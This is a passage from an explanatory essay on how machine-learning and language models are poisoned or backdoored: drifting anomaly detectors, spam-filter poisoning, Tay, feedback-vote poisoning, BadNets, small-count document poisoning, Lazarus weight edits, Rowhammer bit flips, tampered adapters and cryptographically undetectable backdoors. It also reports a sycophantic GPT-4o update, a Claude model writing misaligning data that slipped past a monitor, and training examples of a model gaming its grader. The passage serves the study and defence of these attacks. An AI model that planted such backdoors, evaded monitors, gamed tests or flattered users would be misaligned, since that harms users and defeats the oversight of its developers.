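Comparing the current version with the original measures the total change across all updates. If genuine readings have a standard deviation of 5, random variation alone moves the mean by about 0.8 (5 × √(a/(2 − a))). An alarm set to go off when the mean has shifted by 3 would therefore seldom go off by chance, and the attack would trigger it on the seventh reading. The auditor has to be sure that the saved version is older than the attack. The alarm also can't distinguish an attack from legitimate growth, such as an office hiring more staff.

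Changes can accumulate in the same way in a large model. If a company released new weights every five hours and tolerated a loss of 0.1 points on a safety test each time, the model's score could fall by almost half a point a day without failing any comparison.

The example assumes that the attacker supplies every reading. Genuine readings would pull the mean back towards 100. If the attacker supplies a share f of the readings, the mean stops rising at about f × d/(1 − f) above its starting point. An attacker who supplies half of the readings can therefore shift the mean by about 10, and a shift of 20 takes more than two-thirds of them. The attack would therefore work best when the computer is otherwise idle.

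Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, analysed a detector that resists this attack better. It also learns only from points it has accepted, but it gives every past point equal weight. After n points, a new point at the limit moves the mean by only d/(n + 1), so each step is smaller than the last. If the detector starts with N points, moving the mean by D times d takes at least N(e^D − 1) attack points. With N = 1,000 and d = 10, moving the mean by 20 takes at least about 6,400 points, compared with 40 in the first example.

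This resistance also makes the detector slower to adapt when the office really does change. More generally, Barreno and colleagues say that the more a system learns from new data, the more exposed it is to whoever supplies the data. In their model, retraining in batches also slows an attacker down. One round can move the mean by less than d, however many points the attacker sends, so a shift of twice d takes at least three rounds. With weekly retraining, the operator would have three weeks to notice.

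They warned that gradual attacks on online learners "may be difficult to detect", and proposed testing the system after training, using a set of known intrusions and close variants. This test set is another fixed reference. It works for the intrusions that someone thought to include, so an examiner who had never heard of the atlas phrase would not have been helped by it.

### An early test on a spam filter

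Two years later, some of the same researchers attacked a real program. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The researchers assumed that an organisation would retrain the filter regularly, perhaps every week, to keep up with changing mail.

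In one study, the attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. The organisation labels these messages as spam and trains on them, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as evidence of spam. Adding 101 attack messages to 10,000 others, about 1 per cent, made the filter misclassify so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it. Checking the labels would not have helped, because they were all correct.

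Users would soon notice a filter that had stopped working, but a narrower attack is harder to spot. A company could send spam containing the words it expects in a competitor's bid, so that the filter hides the real bid when it arrives. A well-informed attacker could keep the chosen message out of the inbox about 90 per cent of the time.

The broad attack did leave a trace, because at 2 per cent of the messages, the attack emails contained six to seven times as many words as all the other mail together. Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence that measures how each message would affect the filter and leaves out any that do a lot of harm. It worked well against the broad attack, but it might miss messages that each do only a little harm, like the small steps in the detector example.

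### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and users soon got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the company suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets. O'Reilly's *You created a machine learning application. Now make sure it's secure* presents the episode as poisoning. Microsoft gave roughly the same account in an initial statement, which Ingram (2016) quoted in *Fortune*: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

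The evidence that Tay learned from its users is weaker than this suggests. Many of the offensive tweets came from users who typed "repeat after me" followed by a sentence, which Tay repeated. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, found users of the message board 4chan discussing the trick and wrote about it on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He traced the feature to an older open-source chatbot library with handwritten rules. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* concludes that Microsoft had simply failed to remove a rule before release.

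Microsoft later blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but PCWorld reported that the company did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that Tay also kept the phrases it repeated. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) objected to the word "learning" but accepted that the designers had built Tay to reuse text from its conversations.

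An inspector would need to know which account is true. A chatbot that repeats a sentence on command is unchanged afterwards. If it stores the sentence, someone can find the entry and delete it, as with an agent's notes. If training on the sentence has changed the weights, the operator may have to restore an earlier version. Tay is good evidence that strangers can take over a public system's output in less than a day, but poor evidence that they can change a model's weights.

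### Changing a language model by voting

Experiments with user feedback give better evidence for that. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker can only write prompts and vote on the replies, as any ordinary user can. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, then votes for the false replies and against the true ones.

The main experiments used Zephyr, an open model with about seven billion weights, and 2,000 feedback examples, of which the attacker supplied 10 per cent. The researchers invented an animal called a wag and asked the model to choose between a false statement that wags exist and a true one that they do not. The model chose the false statement 5 per cent of the time before training and up to 65 per cent of the time afterwards. Its score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60 per cent, so that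 test would not have revealed the tampering.

Honest feedback did little to weaken the attack. In a test with false financial news, 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34 per cent to 73 per cent.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In the usual set-up it again answered that wags do not exist, and even with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000 it made the false claim in only 16 per cent of answers. Insecure code was the exception, with the poisoned model skipping a security check in 60 per cent of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training a model to favour something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new claim. A second training method gave smaller effects, with the false choice rising by about 11 points. The researchers did not attack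 a commercial service, which might filter votes or limit how much one account can contribute.

Ordinary users can also make a model's behaviour worse without meaning to. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the training signal, and it thinks this helped weaken another signal that had limited flattery. The new version did well in OpenAI's prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It began returning users to an earlier version three days after completing the release.

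OpenAI could do that quickly because it had kept the earlier version. Unlike in the detector example, the change was large enough to see, but the comparison before release missed it because none of the tests measured flattery.

### Why operators keep updating

Freezing a model would prevent all of these problems, but its knowledge would go out of date. The chatbot that gives Almaty as the capital of Kazakhstan will keep doing so until someone updates it. Spammers change their wording, and a filter that never retrains will miss more and more of their messages. *CLaaS* (2026) points out that the requests agents receive and the tools they use keep changing. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning, argues that operators who ignore the feedback they already receive leave performance "on the table indefinitely".

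When Cursor compared versions of Composer on live users, the model's edits survived in the code 2.28 per cent more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Cursor also reports that after similar training, a model that suggests code as programmers type made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. These figures deserve some caution because they measure users' reactions, and users had also reacted well to the flattering GPT-4o. Kongsilp's result is firmer because he scored actual purchases. The one model he trained on true outcomes for a whole year was still scoring 61 at the end, up from 15.

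Updating can even undo an attack. In the upload example, once the attacker stops, each genuine reading closes 5 per cent of the gap between the mean and its proper value. After 59 readings averaging 100, the mean is back within 1 of where it began. A detector frozen with a mean of 120 would stay there. An updating detector would stay there too if it also rejected readings more than 10 below its mean, because it would throw out most of the genuine ones.

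The recovery also erases the evidence. An auditor who arrives after those 59 readings finds a mean of about 101. Unless the operator has kept old versions of the detector or a log of the readings, the auditor cannot tell that it would once have accepted 125.

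## How models are compromised: poisoned data and altered weights

Using votes to change a model's answers, as was done to Zephyr, works only on a system that learns from its users. Attackers can compromise other models through their original training data or the file that holds the finished weights. An attacker who plants data needs no access to the model but has little control over the result. Editing the file gives quite precise control, but the attacker needs write permission or a way around it. The two methods also leave different evidence, so the method used determines which inspectors have any chance of detecting the tampering.

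### Why training picks up a rare pattern

Take the lender's logistic regression again and add a third input, t, which is 1 if the application contains a certain unusual phrase and 0 if it doesn't. Its coefficient, w, starts at zero. During training, each past loan changes each coefficient by

−η × (p − y) × input

where p is the predicted probability of repayment, y is 1 if the applicant repaid and 0 if not, and η is the step size. In an honest record t is 0, so the change to w is also 0, and a million honest records leave w exactly where it was. A poisoned record contains the phrase and a false note that the applicant repaid. There t and y are both 1, so the record always raises w.

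The applicant with an income of 50,000 and two missed payments had log-odds of −0.8. With a step size of 0.1, 14 poisoned records with the same income and missed payments raise the phrase's weight, w, to about 0.83. The lender now approves this applicant if the application contains the phrase. Fourteen records are enough whether the lender has a thousand honest records or a million. Applications without the phrase get the same predictions as before, because w is multiplied by 0, so the lender's accuracy tests show no change.

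This calculation holds the other coefficients fixed, but the poisoned records push on those too. They push on the income coefficient 50 times as hard as on w, because the income input is 50 and t is 1. Clean records of people who earned 50,000, missed two payments and defaulted push the income coefficient back. The clean data therefore helps concentrate the effect of the poison in w, which ordinary tests never check.

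In a regression, an auditor would see the phrase's weight, w, in the list of coefficients, but a neural network has no separate coefficient for the phrase. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) explains how a network can still hold a backdoor by imagining two networks side by side. One does the ordinary task, the other looks for the trigger, and a final layer overrides the ordinary answer when the trigger is present. An attacker usually can't add a second network because the customer has specified the design, but training on poisoned data can find weights that make one network do both jobs. Gu and colleagues doubt that better designs will remove this ability, because people build neural networks partly to pick out particular properties of an input and treat them specially.

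### From a sticker to 250 documents

*BadNets* began the study of backdoors in neural networks. In the paper's scenario, a customer pays an outside firm to train a model and accepts it only if it reaches an agreed accuracy on a private set of test images. The firm never sees those images, but it can train the model however it likes.

Gu and colleagues first tampered with a model that read handwritten digits, using a small mark in the corner of the image as the trigger, and then with one that read American street signs. The compromised sign reader classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1 per cent, so a customer would have had no reason to reject it. Unlike the stickers on Bo Li's stop sign, the trigger could be anything the attacker chose, including something too ordinary to attract attention.

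The customer may not be able to remove the backdoor by retraining the model. The researchers retrained their model of American signs to recognise Swedish ones, and the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25 per cent on average.

The firm in *BadNets* controlled the whole training procedure, but someone who plants text on the web controls only a few documents among millions. Researchers long assumed that such an attacker would need to supply a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would mean planting 260 million tokens, which would take a lot of work and be rather conspicuous.

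*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* overturned this assumption in October 2025. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The researchers wanted the trained model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

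The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The researchers judged success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They considered a rise of 50 a noticeable breakdown, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in models of different sizes.

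A smaller experiment tested whether the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. The researchers took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through its training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Similar-looking phrases did not set off the switch. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, even when the share varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them.

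The lender's regression suggests why, since honest records had no effect on w. The comparison is imperfect because a network's trigger-detecting neurons also help process ordinary text, so training on clean text can gradually alter them. In the Pythia experiment, at least 1,700 further steps of clean training slowly weakened the backdoor, at rates that Souly and colleagues could not explain.

A reviewer who reads a random sample of the training data will probably miss the poisoned documents. If the other documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-weight model learned from about 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents.

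The experiment is strong evidence about how training works but weaker evidence about what a real attack would take. The researchers chose gibberish as a simple payload they could measure during training, and a subtler one might need more examples. Thirteen billion weights is small for a modern commercial model. The planted documents did not have to get past a developer's filters, and the main experiment stopped before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training may not protect much against backdoors, since some survived safety training in Anthropic's 2024 Sleeper Agents study.

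Searching the data for strange phrases will not catch every trigger either. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article from the security company AISLE, describes coding models that repair flaws correctly in normal projects. When the code comes from the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, they make the same repair but add one extra line, which in this demonstration only printed a message. The trigger was the kernel's file paths and coding style, and the models had been trained not to react to code from other operating systems. Banerjee and Aarne's imagined assistant, which sabotages code written in the style of American federal contractors, is thus fairly close to something one person has already built.

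### Data that passes inspection

Developers screen their training data for harmful content, often with another model. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested this defence at Anthropic. They told a Claude model to write fine-tuning data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning harmful in ways its developers had not intended. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data, and Claude could practise against it.

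Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by putting the behaviour into fiction and role play. A monitor should allow a villain's speech in a story, since banning all such text would remove much of literature. Balcells Obeso and colleagues say the game deliberately favoured the attacker. An outsider would seldom have a copy of the developer's monitor to practise on, although an insider might. The developer also has other defences. Because this attack did not aim to create behaviour that appears only on a rare trigger, tests of the finished model would be more likely to expose it than to expose a backdoor.

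The attack relies on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of example changes its behaviour far more broadly. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code, for instance, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares this to poisoning, because no single example contains anything generally harmful. It also found examples in Tulu, a collection of fine-tuning data, that weaken a model's safety even though no attacker had put them there. So an inspector who finds the responsible examples may still be unable to tell whether anyone planted them.

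The same study suggests that such data might be detectable from its effect on the weights. Each training example pushes the weights in some direction, and the study scores examples by how closely that direction matches the one associated with the unwanted behaviour, so an example that looks innocent could still get a high score. The method takes little enough computation to run on collections of a million examples, and the study proposes using it both to filter data before training and to investigate afterwards. An investigator would need the original training data and would have to know which behaviour to look for.

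Screening can also miss poisoned data because companies often check each data set by itself before mixing it with others. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data can have almost no effect by itself but create a backdoor once it is mixed with clean data.

In the main experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept 5,000 replies that contained only numbers, so the data had no German in it. When they fine-tuned the original model on these lists, it never answered in German. After they added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else.

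It is strange that number lists can carry a preference for German at all. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and it depends on the two models starting from the same weights. But Clarke and colleagues found the effect of dilution in three other settings that don't involve it:

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Examples without matching clean data | Rate | Examples with matching clean data | Rate |
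|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 5,000 poisoned | 0% | 5,000 poisoned, 100,000 clean | 72.0% |
| Writes as if in the 19th century | 600 poisoned | 8.1% | 600 poisoned, 20,000 clean | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 970 poisoned | 6.7% | 194 poisoned, 776 clean | 15.7% |
| Reads a marked digit as 7 | 500 poisoned | 9.8% | 500 poisoned, 9,000 clean | 60.5% |

In the second row, the poisoned examples were obsolete names of American birds, and the clean ones were names still in use. In the third, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the test that marked its work, under an instruction that openly asked for this, and that instruction became the trigger. Developers sometimes add such an instruction so that the model will associate the bad behaviour with it and behave well without it.

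The lender's regression explains most of this. Suppose the lender trained on poisoned records alone. Raising the log-odds by 0.8 takes an increase of 0.8 in w or of only 0.016 in the income coefficient, because 50 × 0.016 = 0.8. Many training methods penalise large coefficients, and if the penalty is on their squares, it is 2,500 times as large for the change to w. The fit therefore attributes nearly all of the effect to income. Adding honest records prevents this, because they include people with the same income who defaulted, which leaves the phrase as the only explanation. In the German experiment, continuing a list of numbers corresponds to income, and the name Michael corresponds to the phrase. Clarke and colleagues propose a regression of this kind as a possible explanation.

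Other explanations fit the results less well. Models produced no German after training on the poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture needed. With 20 times as many poisoned lists, they produced German at most 4 per cent of the time. Removing the name Michael from the poisoned lists eliminated the effect.

The result has limits. The language models had only four to eight billion weights, and the increase in misaligned answers was modest. Clean data worked best when it closely matched the poisoned data in task and format, while unrelated examples weakened the backdoor. One model learned the German habit from 100,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. Even so, training a small model on a suspect data set and finding nothing wrong is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem, because a developer who combines data from several suppliers could add the missing contrast by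 accident. Souly and colleagues had added it on purpose, by pairing every poisoned harmful request in their fine-tuning data with one that lacked the trigger and got a refusal.

The best evidence of poisoning is in the training data, if the developer has kept it. The weights contain much less evidence. The developer's own training procedure set all of them, so there is no earlier, sound version of the model to compare them with. A buyer who never sees the data can examine little except the model itself.

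### Editing the stored weights

A weight file is a long list of numbers that a program can edit directly. Training usually sets these numbers, but the file works no matter how they were chosen. Gu and colleagues had already considered a dishonest trainer who sets some weights by hand. The hard part for the attacker is finding weights that produce the payload without disrupting the model's other behavior.

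The ten-unit credit network shows why this is possible. Suppose unit 7 outputs zero for every realistic applicant. The network multiplies that zero by the output weight v₇, so someone could raise v₇ from 0.3 to 300 without affecting any of these applicants' predictions. If an attacker also changes the unit's incoming weights so that it becomes active for one unusual kind of application, the network has a backdoor but treats everyone else as before.

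Large language models have spare capacity of this kind too. *Lazare, veni foras*, a November 2026 paper by Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes an attack called Lazarus that rewrites fewer than ten almost inactive neurons. The altered neurons stay inactive on ordinary text. When the trigger appears, they activate one after another, each forcing the model to write one token of the payload. The attacker briefly adjusts the edited weights but doesn't train the model as a whole.

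The researchers aimed the attack at agents that type commands into a computer. In an agent model with eight billion weights, they changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons. The payload appeared in at least 98.8 per cent of the test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of those without it. Zeng and colleagues call two larger models "equally vulnerable", but they report lower success rates for one of them, which has 27 billion weights. The attack on that model succeeded 51 per cent of the time when they used 23 example sessions to adjust the edit, and 83.7 per cent when they used about 2,400. An edit fitted to one agent format produced exactly the intended action 40 per cent of the time in another format.

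Normal tests did not reveal the edit, as the edited 27-billion-weight model scored close to the original on competition mathematics and a set of command-line tasks. The small number of neurons does not limit the harm very much, because a payload of a few words can make the computer fetch and run a longer program, which can then do whatever the agent has permission to do.

*TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can make edits of this kind themselves, in models that read images, when someone describes the goal in ordinary language.

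An attacker can get write access to a model file through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Companies that train their own models are therefore exposed, as well as those that download them.

Direct editing is easy to see when the edited weights can be compared with the originals. Legitimate fine-tuning usually changes many weights by small amounts, while Lazarus changes only a few groups of weights by large amounts. Without the original, an inspector has to recognise the altered neurons by their odd structure. A detector built for this purpose flagged 91.4 per cent of edited models, but also 9.7 per cent of unedited ones. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told reporters that reliable detection requires the original weights.

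### Faults in memory

An attacker can also change weights without changing the model's file. When a computer runs a model, it copies the weights into memory, where each weight is a row of bits, or ones and zeros. Flipping one bit can greatly change a weight's value. Some models store weights as eight-bit whole numbers from −128 to 127. In the usual encoding, flipping the leading bit of 3 turns it into −125. In the common 32-bit format for fractions, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

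Faulty hardware or stray radiation sometimes flips bits in memory by accident. An attacker can flip them deliberately with an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same rows of memory so rapidly that it disturbs the electric charge in neighbouring rows. The program doesn't need permission to write to the cells it changes, but it must run on the same machine as the model, which can happen when customers of a cloud company share hardware.

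Flipping bits at random would probably do nothing or break the model in an obvious way, so an attacker who wants a backdoor has to choose the bits carefully. In *TBT*, Rakin, He and Fan (2020) searched for the most useful bits in a small image classifier. Reversing 84 of its 88 million bits was enough to make it put 92 per cent of test images into one chosen category when the trigger was present. On a real machine, however, an attacker may not be able to flip the chosen bits, because some memory cells are hard to disturb.

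When an attacker alters weights only in the memory of a running machine, the stored file stays correct, so an auditor can't detect the tampering by comparing the file with a trusted copy or checking its digital fingerprint. The altered weights disappear when the operator reloads the model, and an investigator who arrives after that may find no evidence except a log of strange outputs. Operators can look for this tampering by checking the weights in memory while the model runs.

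### Tampered adapters

Clarke and colleagues trained only adapters in their language-model experiments, so their results also show that an adapter can carry a backdoor. A company might download a base model from a well-known laboratory, confirm that every weight is genuine, and then add an adapter from a stranger. Checking the base model would not reveal a backdoor in the adapter.

With an adapter, an inspector at least knows where to look, but the adapter's weights are as hard to interpret as any others. A compromised adapter looks like the same kind of file as one that hasn't been tampered with.

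Users often merge an adapter into the base model to make it run faster. The table of weights W becomes W + BA, where B and A are the adapter's two thin tables. Someone who has the original W can subtract it and recover the product BA. In the earlier example, where A has eight rows, every row of the difference is a combination of those eight, apart from rounding. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole table would rarely produce this pattern, so an inspector can tell that someone has merged an adapter. The pattern doesn't show whether the adapter was malicious. Unlike the trace of Lazarus, the change can spread over the whole table, so an inspector who looked only for a few large edits would probably miss it.

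### The supply chain of shared models

Few organisations train large models from scratch. Most adapt one that somebody else has published, often on Hugging Face, the largest public collection. Gu and colleagues warned about this practice in 2017, when it mainly involved image models. They examined how people obtained pre-trained networks and found that an attacker could often have substituted a compromised one.

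More steps now separate a model's developer from its users. Zeng and colleagues point out that the model people run is often not the original release. Someone may have compressed it to fit on a smaller computer, fine-tuned it or merged it with another model.

People who download an altered model place a lot of trust in whoever altered it. Harabor, Ye and colleagues report in *Ghost Hunt* that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has edited out the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and people have downloaded some of them millions of times.

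People want these models because they differ from the originals, so a user who compares the two will always find changes and has to decide whether they are all part of the advertised edit. If the uploader had also added a backdoor, the comparison would show both sets of changes together. To separate them, the user would need to know what an honest edit of this kind looks like, or repeat the edit independently and compare the results.

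A model's popularity offers little protection against tampering, because a million people can download a compromised model without any of them happening to use the trigger. Attackers may even prefer a popular model, since it reaches more victims.

### Malicious code is a different problem

A model download can also contain ordinary malware. Some file formats hold instructions that the computer runs while loading the weights, and an attacker can put harmful instructions there. This attack works even if the weights are unaltered or missing, though people sometimes call this a backdoored model too.

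Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates malicious code in a model file from behaviour hidden in the weights, because malware scanners already deal with such code. A scanner can search the file for instructions that a model shouldn't contain, such as ones that open a network connection. Developers can also choose a format that stores only numbers, which leaves no place for code. Neither measure helps against altered weights. A weight of 0.37 is a valid number whether an honest developer or an attacker put it there, so no single value is suspicious by itself.

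Code in the software around a model can be just as dangerous. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that someone published two malicious versions of a Microsoft package for building AI agents in November 2026. These versions stole login credentials for cloud and software-development services whenever Python started. Nobody had tampered with training data or weights, although the headline uses the word "poisoned". However, the stolen credentials could give an attacker the write access needed to alter a model's weights.

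An agent's model file does not have to contain harmful instructions if the model can write them itself. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of attacks on coding agents, discusses how poisoned data sets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's computer. A scanner could correctly pass such a checkpoint because it contains only numbers. The harmful command does not exist as text until the model writes it, perhaps months after the scan.

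### What has happened outside the laboratory

The reported sabotage at ByteDance is the best-known case involving an insider. In October 2024 the company said that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It also said that the interference had not affected its commercial products or large language models, and that reports of the losses were greatly exaggerated. According to the company's account, which outsiders have mostly had to rely on, the intern disrupted training and nobody found a hidden payload in a finished model. The case is therefore good evidence that insiders can reach the training process, but it does little to show that they have planted backdoors.

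The text that Pliny the Liberator got into DeepSeek R1's training data is closer to the attacks in the research literature, because it arrived through ordinary data collection. Tay is a weaker example, because it may have simply repeated much of what it posted from users' messages.

There are at most a handful of well-documented cases of tampering with the training or weights of a real organisation's model, far fewer than the number of laboratory attacks. The main experiment by Souly and colleagues alone produced 48 models with a working backdoor, counting those trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft has not seen any attacker use Lazarus.

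Attackers may have easier options. Stealing credentials through a software package gives them something they can use at once, while a planted document may never get into a training set, and its author may wait a year to find out. Banerjee and Aarne likewise expect ordinary criminals to mostly stay away from such attacks. But the count of known cases also depends on what victims can notice. Investigators found the malicious Microsoft packages because they could read the code. A company with a well-made backdoor in its model would have nothing to report before someone used the trigger, and might not notice the backdoor even then.

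## What "undetectable" means

Some researchers call a backdoor undetectable when it has evaded a few specific detectors. Others mean they have proved that no practical program can find it. A better detector could overturn the first claim within a year. A proof rules out such a detector, but it may depend on an unproven assumption or apply only to an unusual kind of model.

The word covers at least four claims:

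| Claim | What the inspector can use | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests miss the backdoor | Inputs like those in normal use | Whatever the tester can afford |
| No efficient query test finds it (black-box undetectable) | Any inputs, and the model's outputs | Efficient programs only |
| No efficient reader of the weights finds it (white-box undetectable) | All the weights and the training data | Efficient programs only |
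| Even unlimited computation does not find it (statistically undetectable) | All the weights | Unlimited |

A program is "efficient", in the technical sense used here, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the size of the problem. For n = 256, n³ is about 17 million steps, which a laptop finishes almost at once, while 2ⁿ is about 10⁷⁷ steps, which no computer will ever finish.

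### What a million clean tests show

Random tests usually miss a rare trigger. If a trigger appears in one in a billion ordinary inputs, a million tests have a 0.1 per cent chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about three billion tests.

If a model passes a million tests on ordinary inputs without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate on such inputs is below about 3 in a million. A model that fails on a share p of ordinary inputs would pass all the tests with probability (1 − p)^1,000,000, or about e^(−1,000,000p). This falls to 5 per cent when p is 3 in a million, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. A bound this low is a good result for a model that nobody has tampered with, but a service that answers 100 million queries a day could still fail about 300 times a day within it.

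The bound applies only to inputs that arise in the same way as the test inputs. Even a million clean tests put no limit on the failure rate for inputs an attacker chooses, because someone who knows the trigger can type it and get the payload almost every time.

Testers can choose their inputs too, but they have almost no chance of guessing a long trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word sequences. A clever search might do far better than guessing, so one test program's failure does not show that every program would fail. Showing that requires a precise definition of detection and a proof.

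### The bank's loan model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm, called Snoogle, to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model sees each customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank holds back some labelled data to check the model's accuracy. A dishonest Snoogle could pass this check and still be able to change the decision for any applicant through a tiny edit to the application, such as asking for 20,013 instead of 20,000. It could then sell these edits to people who want loans.

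This backdoor is more flexible than the atlas phrase because the edit can differ for each applicant. Three procedures describe it. Train is the honest training procedure the bank asked for. Backdoor returns a compromised model and a secret key. Activate takes an input and the key, and returns a slightly changed input on which the compromised model gives the opposite answer.

They define detection as a guessing game. An inspector receives a model that came from either Train or Backdoor and has to say which. The inspector's advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

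| P(answers "backdoored", given a model from Backdoor) − P(answers "backdoored", given a model from Train) |

An inspector with an advantage of 0 does no better than guessing, and one with an advantage of 1 is never wrong. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient inspector's advantage is negligible. This means that as n, a security setting such as the length of the key, grows, the advantage eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on.

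An undetectable backdoor must leave accuracy almost unchanged, because if Backdoor produced noticeably less accurate models, an inspector could identify them by measuring accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoned data would usually fail the white-box version of the test, because existing defences can detect the statistical traces it leaves.

Some defenders have a trusted copy of the same model for comparison, but the game leaves this out. The bank has no such copy, because Snoogle's model is the only one there is.

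White-box undetectability is a stronger guarantee than black-box undetectability because a white-box inspector can make every check that a black-box inspector can, and more (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026).

### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can put a black-box undetectable backdoor into any model. In their first, simple version, the attacker divides the numbers in the input into n groups and adds a check to the model. The check tests whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even, and an input passes if the results match a secret pattern of n bits. An input passes by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a trillion for n = 40, but the attacker can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. The flaw in this version is that anyone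 who reads the pattern out of the network can use the backdoor too.

Digital signatures remove that flaw. A software company signs an update with a secret signing key, and each customer's computer checks the signature with a public verification key. Neither the verification key nor a collection of old signatures helps anyone forge a new one.

In the full construction, the model runs a signature check beside the original network. The check treats one part of the input as a message, one bit as the answer the attacker wants, and the rest as a signature covering both. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it gives the original network's answer. Snoogle puts the verification key in the model and keeps the signing key. The input needs room for a signature, which could hide in the last digits of an image's pixel values but would be harder to fit into a short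 loan application.

The compromised model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input would have forged a signature, so if no efficient program can forge signatures, no efficient tester can find this backdoor by querying the model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

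The construction is not designed to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, who may well recognise it and refuse the model. But that reader cannot produce an input that activates the backdoor, because the verification key cannot be used to sign anything. An investigator who had collected a thousand doctored applications could not make another one either.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

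Another construction by the same researchers hides the backdoor from inspectors who read every weight. It works on a training method called random Fourier features, which produces a network of this form:

decision = sign of the sum over all i of wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the list of input numbers, gᵢ is a list of random weights of the same length, and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The product gᵢ·x means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The trainer draws every gᵢ and bᵢ at the start and never changes them, so training sets only the output weights wᵢ.

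An honest trainer draws the entries of gᵢ from a normal distribution. The attacker picks a secret list s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is always very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5 or −1.5. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds s to the input. This shifts the angle inside each cosine by some number of full turns plus half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. With two units, the calculation looks like this:

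| Unit | gᵢ·x + bᵢ | Cosine before | gᵢ·s | Cosine after adding s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 3.5 | −0.81 |
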